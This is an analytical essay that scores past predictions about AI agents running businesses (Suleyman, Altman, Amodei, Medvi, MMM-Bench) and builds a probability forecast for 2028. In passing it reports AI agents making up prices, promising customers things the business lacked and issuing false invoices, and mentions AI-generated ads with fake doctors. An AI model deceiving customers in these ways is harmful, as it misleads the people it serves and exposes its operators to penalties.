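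One of Backlund's examples did less well. Backlund thought an agent could "definitely" find unattractive websites, contact their owners and build replacements. GPT-5.6 Sol tried something very similar in the September trial when it offered to repair 20 people's web pages, and nobody replied. An agent can carry out such a plan, as Backlund said, but people may not pay for the work.

In June 2026, Petersson made a forecast for vending machines, Walmart and health care, putting the wait for vending machines at zero years. Even that part can't be scored. The office machines had reached positive margins by then, but Anthropic hadn't published their inference costs, and Petersson hadn't said whether the company had to make a profit for the forecast to be correct.

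After MMM-Bench, Andon Labs concluded that leading models were getting close to running a profitable business alone. "Close" needs a definition here, because the five businesses that came nearest to breaking even, losing $18 to $95, were all among the ten that sold nothing. Fable's permit-report business lost $134, but it had four paying customers and was probably closer to becoming a real business.

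### Suleyman's deadlines

Suleyman is one of the few people who made a prediction whose deadline has passed. The Decoder's *Deepmind founder proposes a new kind of Turing test* reported in 2023 that he expected AI to create and sell products autonomously within two years. This is The Decoder's paraphrase, and his own wording may have been more careful.

Suleyman's prediction, as reported, was false. The nearest candidate in 2025 was Clothius, an agent that designed and sold T-shirts and hats at Anthropic, but people still checked its purchases. MMM-Bench, which opened on 30 November 2026, was the first of the main field experiments in which agents created products and sold them to strangers with little human help. Suleyman was right about the direction of progress but more than a year too early, and the agents in MMM-Bench sold their products at a loss.

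In 2023, Mustafa Suleyman predicted that within five years an AI would turn $100,000 into $1 million in a few months, "largely on its own", according to Boys Who Cried AI, a hobby archive of AI predictions. The archive's entry, *Mustafa Suleyman*, lists the forecast as open until 2028.

That wording leaves out the retail platform, so an agent could satisfy it through lucky trading without running a business. This could easily happen, because by 2028 many people will probably have given an agent $100,000 to trade with. A well-written question on a forecasting site would avoid this problem by stating in advance which sources of income count, which costs to subtract and who decides the result.

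Two agents have had assignments roughly like Suleyman's test. Luna had $100,000 to run a shop, and Lobstar Wilde had $50,000 to turn into $1 million. Neither was a proper attempt at the test, but the two cases don't suggest that an agent was close to passing it in 2026.

Suleyman's Davos prediction is also unresolved. He expected the abilities of an AI entrepreneur to be "widely available for very cheap", perhaps even as open source, by early 2029 or the end of the decade at the latest. This prediction is more demanding in one respect, because one expensive agent that made a profit would not fulfill it. The agents in Bottleneck Labs' trial cost about $400 in inference for three days' work, which was not very cheap, though prices have been falling fast.

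### The billion-dollar company with one employee

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the best-known prediction about AI and business at a conference in September 2023. Confino (2024) reported in *Could AI create a one-person unicorn* that Altman and some friends who also ran technology companies had a betting pool on "the first year that there is a one-person billion-dollar company". Altman said that such a company "now will happen" because of AI.

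Altman didn't say which year he had bet on, so his public prediction had no deadline and outsiders can't check whether he won.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said at an Anthropic event in May 2025 that the first one-person billion-dollar company would appear in 2026. *Meaning in the Age of AI*, a web essay, puts his confidence at 70–80% and lists the likely fields as proprietary trading (trading with a firm's own money), developer tools and automated customer service. A transcript published by traeai shows that the billion dollars refers to the company's valuation, not its sales.

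Amodei returned to the prediction in May 2026, saying "We're actually on track to achieve it," according to Eastern Eye. According to daax-dev's summary of the talk, there were two-person companies worth hundreds of millions of dollars, with seven months left. To fulfill the prediction, such a company would still have had to become several times more valuable and go from two people to one.

By 5 December 2026, no widely reported company clearly qualified. The prediction is open for another few weeks but will probably turn out false. A company could reach that value privately this year and become known only later, so a final verdict may have to wait.

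Because Amodei gave a probability, we can also score how confident he was. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. Taking the middle of his range, 75%:

if it happens: (0.75 − 1)² ≈ 0.06

if it doesn't: (0.75 − 0)² ≈ 0.56

A 50% prediction would have scored 0.25 whatever the outcome. One bad score doesn't show that Amodei is a bad forecaster, since well-judged 75% predictions fail a quarter of the time. We would need a few dozen such predictions to tell whether he is overconfident.

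Another common claim is that the technology for a one-person unicorn already exists and only the right founder is missing. Angela Jiang of Anthropic reportedly made this claim in May 2026, adding that success would still depend on the market. The investor James Currier had told Confino much the same more than two years earlier, when models were far weaker, saying "the technology doesn't need to get better". If no such company appears, supporters can blame the founders or the market, so the claim is almost impossible to disprove.

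### Medvi

The company most often said to have fulfilled Altman's prediction is Medvi, which sells weight-loss drugs online. The Star's *How AI helped 1 man (and his brother) build a US$1.8 billion* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, describes how Matthew Gallagher started Medvi in September 2024 with $20,000 and more than a dozen AI tools. In 2025 the company had sales of $401 million and a net profit of $65 million, figures the Times checked against its accounts. Altman wrote to the Times that he appeared to have won his bet.

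Medvi doesn't strictly meet the prediction, because Gallagher employs his brother and has two engineers on contract, and the company has no official valuation. Dan Sutera, a startup founder, told Confino in 2024 that a company that relied on contractors would count only with a caveat.

The valuation is the smaller problem. A price of $1 billion would be about 15 times Medvi's 2025 profit, which wouldn't be extraordinary for a company growing this fast. But the $1.8 billion in the headlines is projected sales for 2026. Medvi was taking in a little over $3 million a day at the time, or about $1.1 billion a year, so it needed to keep growing quickly to meet that projection.

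Medvi's profit margin may also have been shrinking. According to the article, its total profit so far is $70 million to $80 million, which leaves at most $15 million for all the months outside 2025. If Medvi took in $3 million a day for just two months of 2026, its margin over those months was at most about 8%, half the 2025 margin.

Who ran the company matters more for forecasts about AI agents. Gallagher chose the product, tested the software and worked nearly all his waking hours. AI wrote the code and advertising copy, made the images and answered customers. Medvi handles the marketing and the website and outsources medical care, prescriptions, pharmacy services and shipping, according to EMARKETER's *Fake doctor ads ignite firestorm for GLP-1 marketer*. The count of two employees excludes the doctors and pharmacists because other companies pay them.

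Medvi also relied on people more as it grew, though one would expect the opposite if AI were gradually taking over management. Its chatbot made up drug prices, which Gallagher honoured, and offered hair-loss drugs that the company didn't sell. It passed more than 1,000 callers to Gallagher's own phone, so he turned to his partner companies for customer service. He also replaced AI accounting tools with an accounting firm and hired agencies to help buy advertisements.

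Finally, the accounts may leave out costs that Medvi has yet to pay. On 20 February 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sent the company a warning letter about misbranding its drugs, as Drug Discovery and Development reported. Forrester's *Beware The Magical Two-Person, $1 Billion AI-Driven Startup* notes that the letter threatened seizure or an injunction if Medvi didn't fix the violations. Forrester also cites reports of AI-generated advertising with fake doctors and fabricated before-and-after photographs. If those advertisements brought in many of the customers, some of Medvi's profit came from misleading people, and AI mainly made the deception cheaper.

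### Other large sums

The software company Base44 is a cleaner example of what one person can do with AI. Maor Shlomo built it in four months, according to *Solo founders are using AI to do the work of entire teams* (Nolan, 2026). Its customers describe an app to a chatbot, which builds it. Base44 was making nearly $1.5 million within a month of its launch in February 2025, and the website company Wix bought it that June for $80 million.

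Shlomo gave agents much of the routine work, including sorting user feedback, testing the software and turning new code into daily marketing posts. But he made the decisions, and he shut down his customer support bot after two weeks because he needed to read the complaints himself. He also set alarms for every two to three hours at night to check that the servers were running. He eventually sold the company partly because he lacked the marketing expertise to expand it, a weakness he shared with most of the agents running online businesses.

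Truth Terminal and Lobstar Wilde are the two best-known cases of an agent ending up with the money itself. In both, the money came from meme coins that people wanted largely because an AI was involved.

| Case | Reported sum | Who made the decisions | Was the story the product? | Were costs counted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medvi, 2025 | $401 million in sales | The founder | No | Yes, except possible penalties |
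| Base44, 2025 | $80 million sale price | The founder | Partly, as marketing | Not published |
| Truth Terminal, from 2024 | Over $1 million in a wallet | The agent promoted the coin, and traders set its price | Yes | No |
| Lobstar Wilde, 2026 | Coins worth $250,000 to $442,000 | Strangers created and donated the coins | Yes | No |

In these cases, no agent without a person in charge made a large profit by selling a product that people would have wanted anyway.

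The two companies need a comparison even as evidence of what AI can do for a human founder. Plenty of Fish, a dating website, made $10 million in profit in 2008 with its founder as the only employee, long before language models could have helped. Nolan cites US census figures of 29.8 million businesses with no employees and a combined revenue of about $1.7 trillion, an average of about $57,000 each. With so many attempts, a few enormous successes are weak evidence of the next founder's chances.

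AI costs can also offset some of the savings on staff. J.P. Eggers, who teaches entrepreneurship at New York University, told Nolan that AI bills can become comparable to the salaries they replace. At small startups whose agents run all the time, these bills can reach hundreds of thousands of dollars a month. Unless a company publishes its AI bill, its number of employees is a poor guide to its operating costs.

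### Which predictions did well

The table gives the milestone that fits each prediction best, since hardly anyone specified one.

| Who and when | Prediction | Milestone | Deadline | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suleyman, 2023 | AI will create and sell products autonomously | Unsupervised, profit not required | 2025 | False |
| Suleyman, 2023 | An agent will turn $100,000 into $1 million | Supervised business | 2028 | Open |
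| Altman, September 2023 | A one-person billion-dollar company will happen | Supervised business | None | Too vague |
| Suleyman, January 2024 | Cheap AI entrepreneurs will be widely available | Unsupervised profitable business | Early 2029 to end of decade | Open |
| Amodei, May 2025 | A one-person billion-dollar company will appear | Supervised business | End of 2026 | Open, probably false |
| AI Digest, 2025 | Agents will get better at working together | Supervised work | None | True |
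| Anthropic, June 2025 | Most of the shop's failures have clear paths to improvement | Supervised business | None | True |
| Anthropic, June 2025 | AI middle managers are plausibly on the horizon | Supervised business | None | Too vague |
| Andon Labs, August 2025 | Agents are not ready to manage businesses alone | Unsupervised profitable business | Present | True |
| Anthropic, December 2025 | Agents are on the cusp of running a business by themselves | Unsupervised profitable business | None | Too vague |
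| Andon Labs' founders, 2026 | An agent can run a simple online business, with little chance of success | Unsupervised, profit not required | Present | True |
| Petersson, June 2026 | Zero years for vending machines, two for Walmart, five for health care | Not clear | 2026, 2028 and 2031 | Too vague |
| Andon Labs, December 2026 | Agents are getting close to a profitable business | Unsupervised profitable business | None | Too vague |

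Two of the four true predictions were about the direction of progress, and the other two described what agents could already do. None of them required a profit by a future date. The experimenters made all four, probably because they watched agents fail every day and could see which failures had an obvious fix. Their record was no better when they used words like "horizon", "cusp" and "close". Three of the five predictions that were too vague to score relied on such words.

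The evidence that people who name dates are worse forecasters is thin, because they took a risk that the others avoided and only one of their deadlines has clearly passed. It is still some reason to treat Suleyman's and Amodei's dates as optimistic, especially since both run companies that sell AI.

Predictions about what kind of company would succeed have been surprisingly accurate. In 2024 the investor Alex Gurevich told Confino that the first one-person unicorn would probably be a consumer software company or an online shop selling directly to the public, and probably not an AI company. Base44 and Medvi fit his two categories, though neither is a one-person unicorn and Base44's product is itself AI. Sutera expected the founder to be a salesperson, and an investor who has advised Gallagher attributes Medvi's success partly to Gallagher's knowledge of marketing.

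A useful baseline for all of these forecasters is to predict each year that agents will handle more of the work than the year before but still not make a full-cost profit without supervision. From 2023 to 2026, that prediction would have been right about every main field experiment with published costs. It required no knowledge of AI, but it will fail the first time an agent makes such a profit, so forecasters who want to beat it have to predict when that will happen.

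## Turning the evidence into a dated forecast

To predict when an agent will first make such a profit, a forecaster has to weigh a run of failures against rapid progress in the underlying models. Consider this forecast:

"By 31 December 2028, an AI agent will have run a small online business for 12 consecutive months at a profit after all costs, with no human making, approving or correcting its decisions. The agent will have started the business itself and made at least $12,000 in sales to customers with no connection to the experiment."

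The owner may open the accounts, set spending caps and pay people for physical work. The forecast includes a sales minimum because an agent could otherwise meet it by selling two $10 documents and doing nothing else all year.

A 12-month run has to begin by 1 January 2028, only 13 months after MMM-Bench opened. Even on METR's fastest trend, the best models would by then only just be completing half of the programming tasks that take a person a year. A breakthrough in mid-2028 would help only a business that was already running. The forecast can allow the owner to schedule upgrades to newer models in advance, but replacing a model because it is making bad decisions counts as correcting it.

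"An AI agent" could also mean any agent anywhere, and with enough attempts, one will succeed by luck. It is easier to start with the chance that a single serious attempt, which the owner announces in advance, succeeds. With the illustrative numbers below, that chance is about 10%.

### What 15 failures rule out

None of the 15 businesses in MMM-Bench made a profit. Suppose that each had the same chance p of making one, independently of the others. The chance that all 15 would fail is (1 − p)^15. Setting this to 5% gives the highest success rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

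(1 − p)^15 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/15) ≈ 0.18

The 95% upper limit on the success rate is therefore about 18%. If the true rate were higher, there would have been a more than 95% chance of at least one business making a profit.

One simple way to get a best guess, rather than a limit, is to assume that every success rate from 0% to 100% was equally likely before the trial. After n failures and no successes, the estimate is then 1 ÷ (n + 2). For 15 failures, that is 1/17, or about 6%.

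Both figures are weaker than they look, partly because the 15 businesses were not independent attempts. Only three models ran them, and all 15 shared a set of rules, an advertising system and a week in the Christmas season. In the extreme case, where each model's five businesses were certain to succeed or fail together, the trial would amount to three attempts, and the limit would rise to 1 − 0.05^(1/3), or about 63%. The businesses were not that closely linked, since Fable's losses ranged from $95 to $503.

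Adding Bottleneck Labs' eight runs would give 23 failures and lower the limit to about 12%. That would overstate the precision, because it mixes in older models, looser rules and two runs that people stopped.

The length of the trial is a bigger problem. A year is about 114 times as long as 77 hours, and the 18% applies only to making a profit, before inference costs, in the first three days. Over a year, a business has time to win repeat orders but also to make a ruinous mistake. Good early results can mislead, as the Stockholm café's busy first two weeks did.

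The agent in the forecast would also run on newer models, and a limit calculated from one model generation can go out of date quickly. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, recalls that in 2024 a model could solve almost no problems in a high school mathematics competition. By autumn 2026 AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics. A forecaster who had counted AI's failures on such problems in 2024 would have calculated a very low limit that would have been useless two years later.

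### Reasons to expect success soon

Anthropic's office shop went from steady losses to mostly positive margins within a year. Anthropic did this without training a model to run a shop, so such training is an obvious improvement for developers to try. Simulated businesses suit reinforcement learning because they produce a score automatically.

Newer models have already improved in simulation. On Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, GPT-6 Astra finishes the year with an average of $15,515, 61% more than GPT-5.6 Sol. But the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, sold nothing in MMM-Bench. Training on simulated customers might mostly teach a model to manage stock for customers who are already there, and little about how to find them.

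Cheaper inference would help a business that already has sales. At the rate in Bottleneck Labs' 72-hour trial, a year of inference costs about $49,000. Covering that would take about 620 sales at $79, the average price of Rescheck Desk's permit reports. If inference cost a tenth as much, about 62 sales would cover it.

However, all 15 businesses in MMM-Bench lost money before inference costs, so even free inference would not have made any of them profitable. Lower prices also don't always mean lower bills. Patel cites OpenAI figures showing that, over one summer, the heaviest AI users among OpenAI's researchers went from using about $1,000 of coding agents a day to over $7,000 a day. An owner whose agent seems to be working may similarly give it more to do.

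More people will also try to run businesses with AI agents. In September 2026, Andon Labs began opening Pion to outsiders through a waiting list, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Pion is the platform on which Andon Labs runs its own agents' businesses. Wider access should produce more successes and, if owners publish their accounts, much better evidence about how rare success is.

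### Which failures are likely to last

A failure that newer models have reduced will probably keep shrinking. A failure that scaffolding has hidden may come back when the business changes, and one that returned in a harder job is unlikely to disappear by January 2028.

| Failure | Did newer models reduce it? | Did the set-up hide it? | Did it return in a harder job? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling below cost | Probably | Partly, by displaying costs | Not noticeably |
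| Forgetting decisions | Unclear | Partly, with notes and customer records | Yes, at the store and the café |
| Pleasing customers at the firm's expense | Partly | Yes, with prompts and purchase checks | Yes |
| Finding customers | Slightly | Yes, because offices supplied them | Yes, online and on the street |
| Judging what people will buy | No clear sign | Yes, because office staff made requests | Yes |

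Selling below cost is the only failure a forecaster can mostly ignore. Forgetting matters more over 12 months than over three days, but better records should fix much of it.

Agents still please customers in the moment at the business's expense, but in a different way. Claudius gave discounts, whereas Gemini 4 Neon promised customers things it did not yet have, as Faisal reported. Software can block a price below cost fairly easily, but a rule that catches every promise the business can't keep is harder to write.

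If the forecast proves wrong, the most likely reason is that agents still struggle to find customers. Fable's 11 sales were an improvement on the earlier trials, but they all came from paid advertising, which brought in only 41 cents of revenue per dollar spent.

There is even less sign of progress in strategic judgment. Slashdot quotes a reporter who visited Andon Market after five months and found nobody else in the shop on a sunny weekday afternoon. One of the clerks described the work as "almost like I'm running the store", with an AI that has a checklist. Online, Andon Labs thought GPT-6.2 Astra preferred to do nothing more out of pessimism than because of the data, according to 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026). The instructions may be part of the cause, and an owner might fix this by telling the agent how much it may lose while it learns. But an agent with a bigger budget still has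 to recognise which product is worth spending it on.

Competition could offset some of the improvement. The web page *Andon Labs* describes Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation the company already runs in which agents manage rival machines at one location. Real agents would compete for the same advertising. Fable spent about $2.64 per click and would have earned about $2.54 per click at a typical human conversion rate. If all that spending went on advertisements and rival agents raised the price of a click by 20%, Fable's break-even conversion rate would rise from 4.2% to 5%.

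### Starting from forecasts of general AI progress

Forecasts of general AI progress are a useful starting point because a sufficiently capable agent would presumably overcome most of these failures. Earlier in 2026, Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. As of November 2026, Patel expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030 and considers 2027 plausible.

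Patel first argues that AI is already speeding up its own development, citing METR's findings at Anthropic and Anthropic's report that Claude led over 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Patel then takes mathematics as a sign of how fast AI can improve when a computer can check the answer. AI research is similar, Patel thinks, because a lab can measure whether a new method makes training more efficient without a theory of why it works. Once AI can do this research, Patel expects it to make as much progress in a single year as separated GPT-3 from GPT-6.

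Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has a median forecast of 2040 for full automation. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil and Patel disagree mainly about a feedback loop in which better AI does better AI research with roughly fixed computing power and data. Patel expects enormous gains from this loop, while Erdil thinks they are possible but doesn't find the evidence strong enough to make them likely.

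An earlier podcast with Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, gives another reason for long timelines. The Industrial Revolution needed changes in farming, transport, law and finance as well as more powerful engines, and very capable AI may likewise be only one of many changes needed to transform the economy. Erdil seems to have shortened his timeline since then, as Patel has, although "AGI" and "full automation" are not quite the same milestone.

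Neither forecast is about small businesses. Patel's is about AI research, where feedback is quick and measurable, so it is little evidence of whether agents can sell permit reports to strangers. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel says that current AI is worse than people at almost everything, and that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't do a video editor's job. Patel's forecast would still be correct if superintelligence arrived in 2029, but that would be too late for a business that had to open by January 2028.

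Erdil's median for full automation, by contrast, is too late as an estimate of when agents could run small businesses. Full automation includes surgery, plumbing and running a government, but many people with no special talent run profitable online shops. An agent could do the same many years before AI automates everything else, and without the wider economic changes that Erdil and Besiroglu discussed.

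The more useful number is the chance that AI will match the best human experts by 1 January 2028. If Erdil's 20% were spread evenly through the end of 2028, about half (10%) would fall before that date. Daniel Kokotajlo, who debated Erdil, puts the chance before 2029 above 50% and expects superintelligence in 2027. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano, an AI safety researcher, sees a one-in-three chance within a year unless developers slow down. The calculation below puts the chance by 1 January 2028 at 20%, closer to Erdil's view, because the more dramatic forecasts rely on a feedback loop that nobody has yet observed from start to finish.

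### Four steps

For the attempt to succeed, four things have to go right:

- **Capability:** The agent can do all the work, including building the product, serving customers and keeping the accounts.
- **Reliability:** It gets through the year without a ruinous loss or a decision that someone has to correct.
- **Permission:** The bank, the platforms and the owner let it keep running.
- **Demand:** Enough strangers buy from it to cover every cost.

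The probabilities in the table are illustrative guesses. Each assumes that the steps above it have succeeded.

| Step | Ordinary progress (80% likely) | Expert-level AI by January 2028 (20% likely) | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 75% | 100% | 80% |
| Reliability | 50% | 90% | 60% |
| Permission | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Demand | 12% | 60% | 30% |
| All four | 3% | 38% | 10% |

The estimate for capability is high even with ordinary progress because all three models in MMM-Bench put five businesses online within days. The estimate for reliability is lower because Bottleneck Labs had to stop two of its seven agents within 72 hours, though spending caps would prevent many of the most expensive errors. The estimate for permission is the same in both columns because being smarter doesn't exempt an agent from a platform's ban.

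The 12% for demand is double the 6% estimate from MMM-Bench. Newer models and a full year should help, but the business also has to pay for its inference. Even for expert-level AI, the estimate is only 60%, because competitors could rent the same AI.

Multiplying the combined column gives:

0.80 × 0.60 × 0.70 × 0.30 ≈ 0.10

Demand affects the forecast most. If demand were certain in both scenarios, the chance of success would rise from 10% to 34%. Making permission certain instead would raise it to only 14%, reliability to 13% and capability to 11%. A forecaster with limited time should therefore study conversion rates and repeat orders before reading about new model releases.

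General AI progress still matters a great deal because it affects three of the four steps. The expert-level scenario is only 20% likely, but it contributes about three-quarters of the 10% forecast. With Erdil's 10% chance of expert-level AI by January 2028, the forecast falls to about 7%. With Christiano's one-in-three chance it rises to 15%, and with a 50% chance it would be 20%. People who disagree about superintelligence can therefore reasonably reach forecasts that differ by a factor of three from the same shop accounts.

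### How the calculation can mislead

The most serious mistake is to treat linked steps as independent. An agent that gets through a year without a bad error is probably more capable, and so more likely to find customers. In the table, the chance that expert-level AI has arrived rises from 20% at the start to 37.5% among attempts that have passed the first three steps. This is why the combined figure for demand is as high as 30%.

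Suppose a forecaster instead estimates the chance of each step in isolation. On the same assumptions, the estimates would be 80%, 58%, 70% and about 22%, which multiply to 7%. This understates the chance of success by nearly a third, even though each estimate is correct.

Links between the conditions can also lower the combined probability. Qwen's false invoices might have brought in money, but it would eventually have lost its Stripe account because of them. If the agents that sell most are also the ones that platforms ban, either the 70% estimate for permission or the 30% estimate for demand is too high.

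Adding more steps tends to lower the overall estimate, because people hesitate to call anything 99% likely. A forecaster who divides the same business into ten steps and gives each a cautious 90% will get 35% overall, even if most of the steps are trivial.

A single chain can also leave out second chances. Over 12 months an agent could try a product, drop it and try another. If 12% were the chance for each product, and four products succeeded or failed independently, the chance that at least one would succeed is:

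1 − 0.88^4 ≈ 0.40

The table's 12% is meant to cover the whole year, but it depends heavily on whether agents learn from a product that fails. Astra chose to stop advertising and Luna repeatedly ordered candles, which is not encouraging.

Finally, the 10% estimate is less precise than it looks. If the combined figure for demand could be anywhere from 10% to 50%, the estimate ranges from about 3% to 17%, even with the other steps held fixed.

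### From one attempt to twenty

Now suppose that 20 owners announce serious attempts and all start by 1 January 2028. With independent 10% chances, at least one would succeed 88% of the time, like the 20 gamblers taking Suleyman's test. But the attempts share the same state of AI, so they are not independent. With expert-level AI, at least one success is almost certain. With ordinary progress, each attempt has about a 3% chance, and at least one of the 20 succeeds about 47% of the time:

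0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.47 ≈ 0.58

Even 58% is probably too high, because many of the 20 agents would run on the same model, share its weaknesses and perhaps sell similar products. If they all succeeded or failed together, the chance of at least one success would fall back to 10%. As of December 2026, a reasonable forecast is about a one-in-three chance that at least one of 20 announced attempts succeeds by the end of 2028.

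The chance that at least one agent succeeds is higher than the chance that any particular agent does, because thousands of people may try. But successful owners may keep quiet, as successful traders do, and forecasters can't use unrevealed successes to score a forecast.

Forecasters can revise these numbers before 2028. If Andon Labs repeats MMM-Bench in 2027 with the same rules and a longer run, and two or three of 15 businesses make a profit before inference costs, the 12% estimate for demand will look too low. If conversion rates approach the human level but every business still loses money, advertising is probably too expensive for this kind of shop, and better models alone may not be enough. If no one has started a serious attempt by 1 January 2028, the forecast will already have failed.
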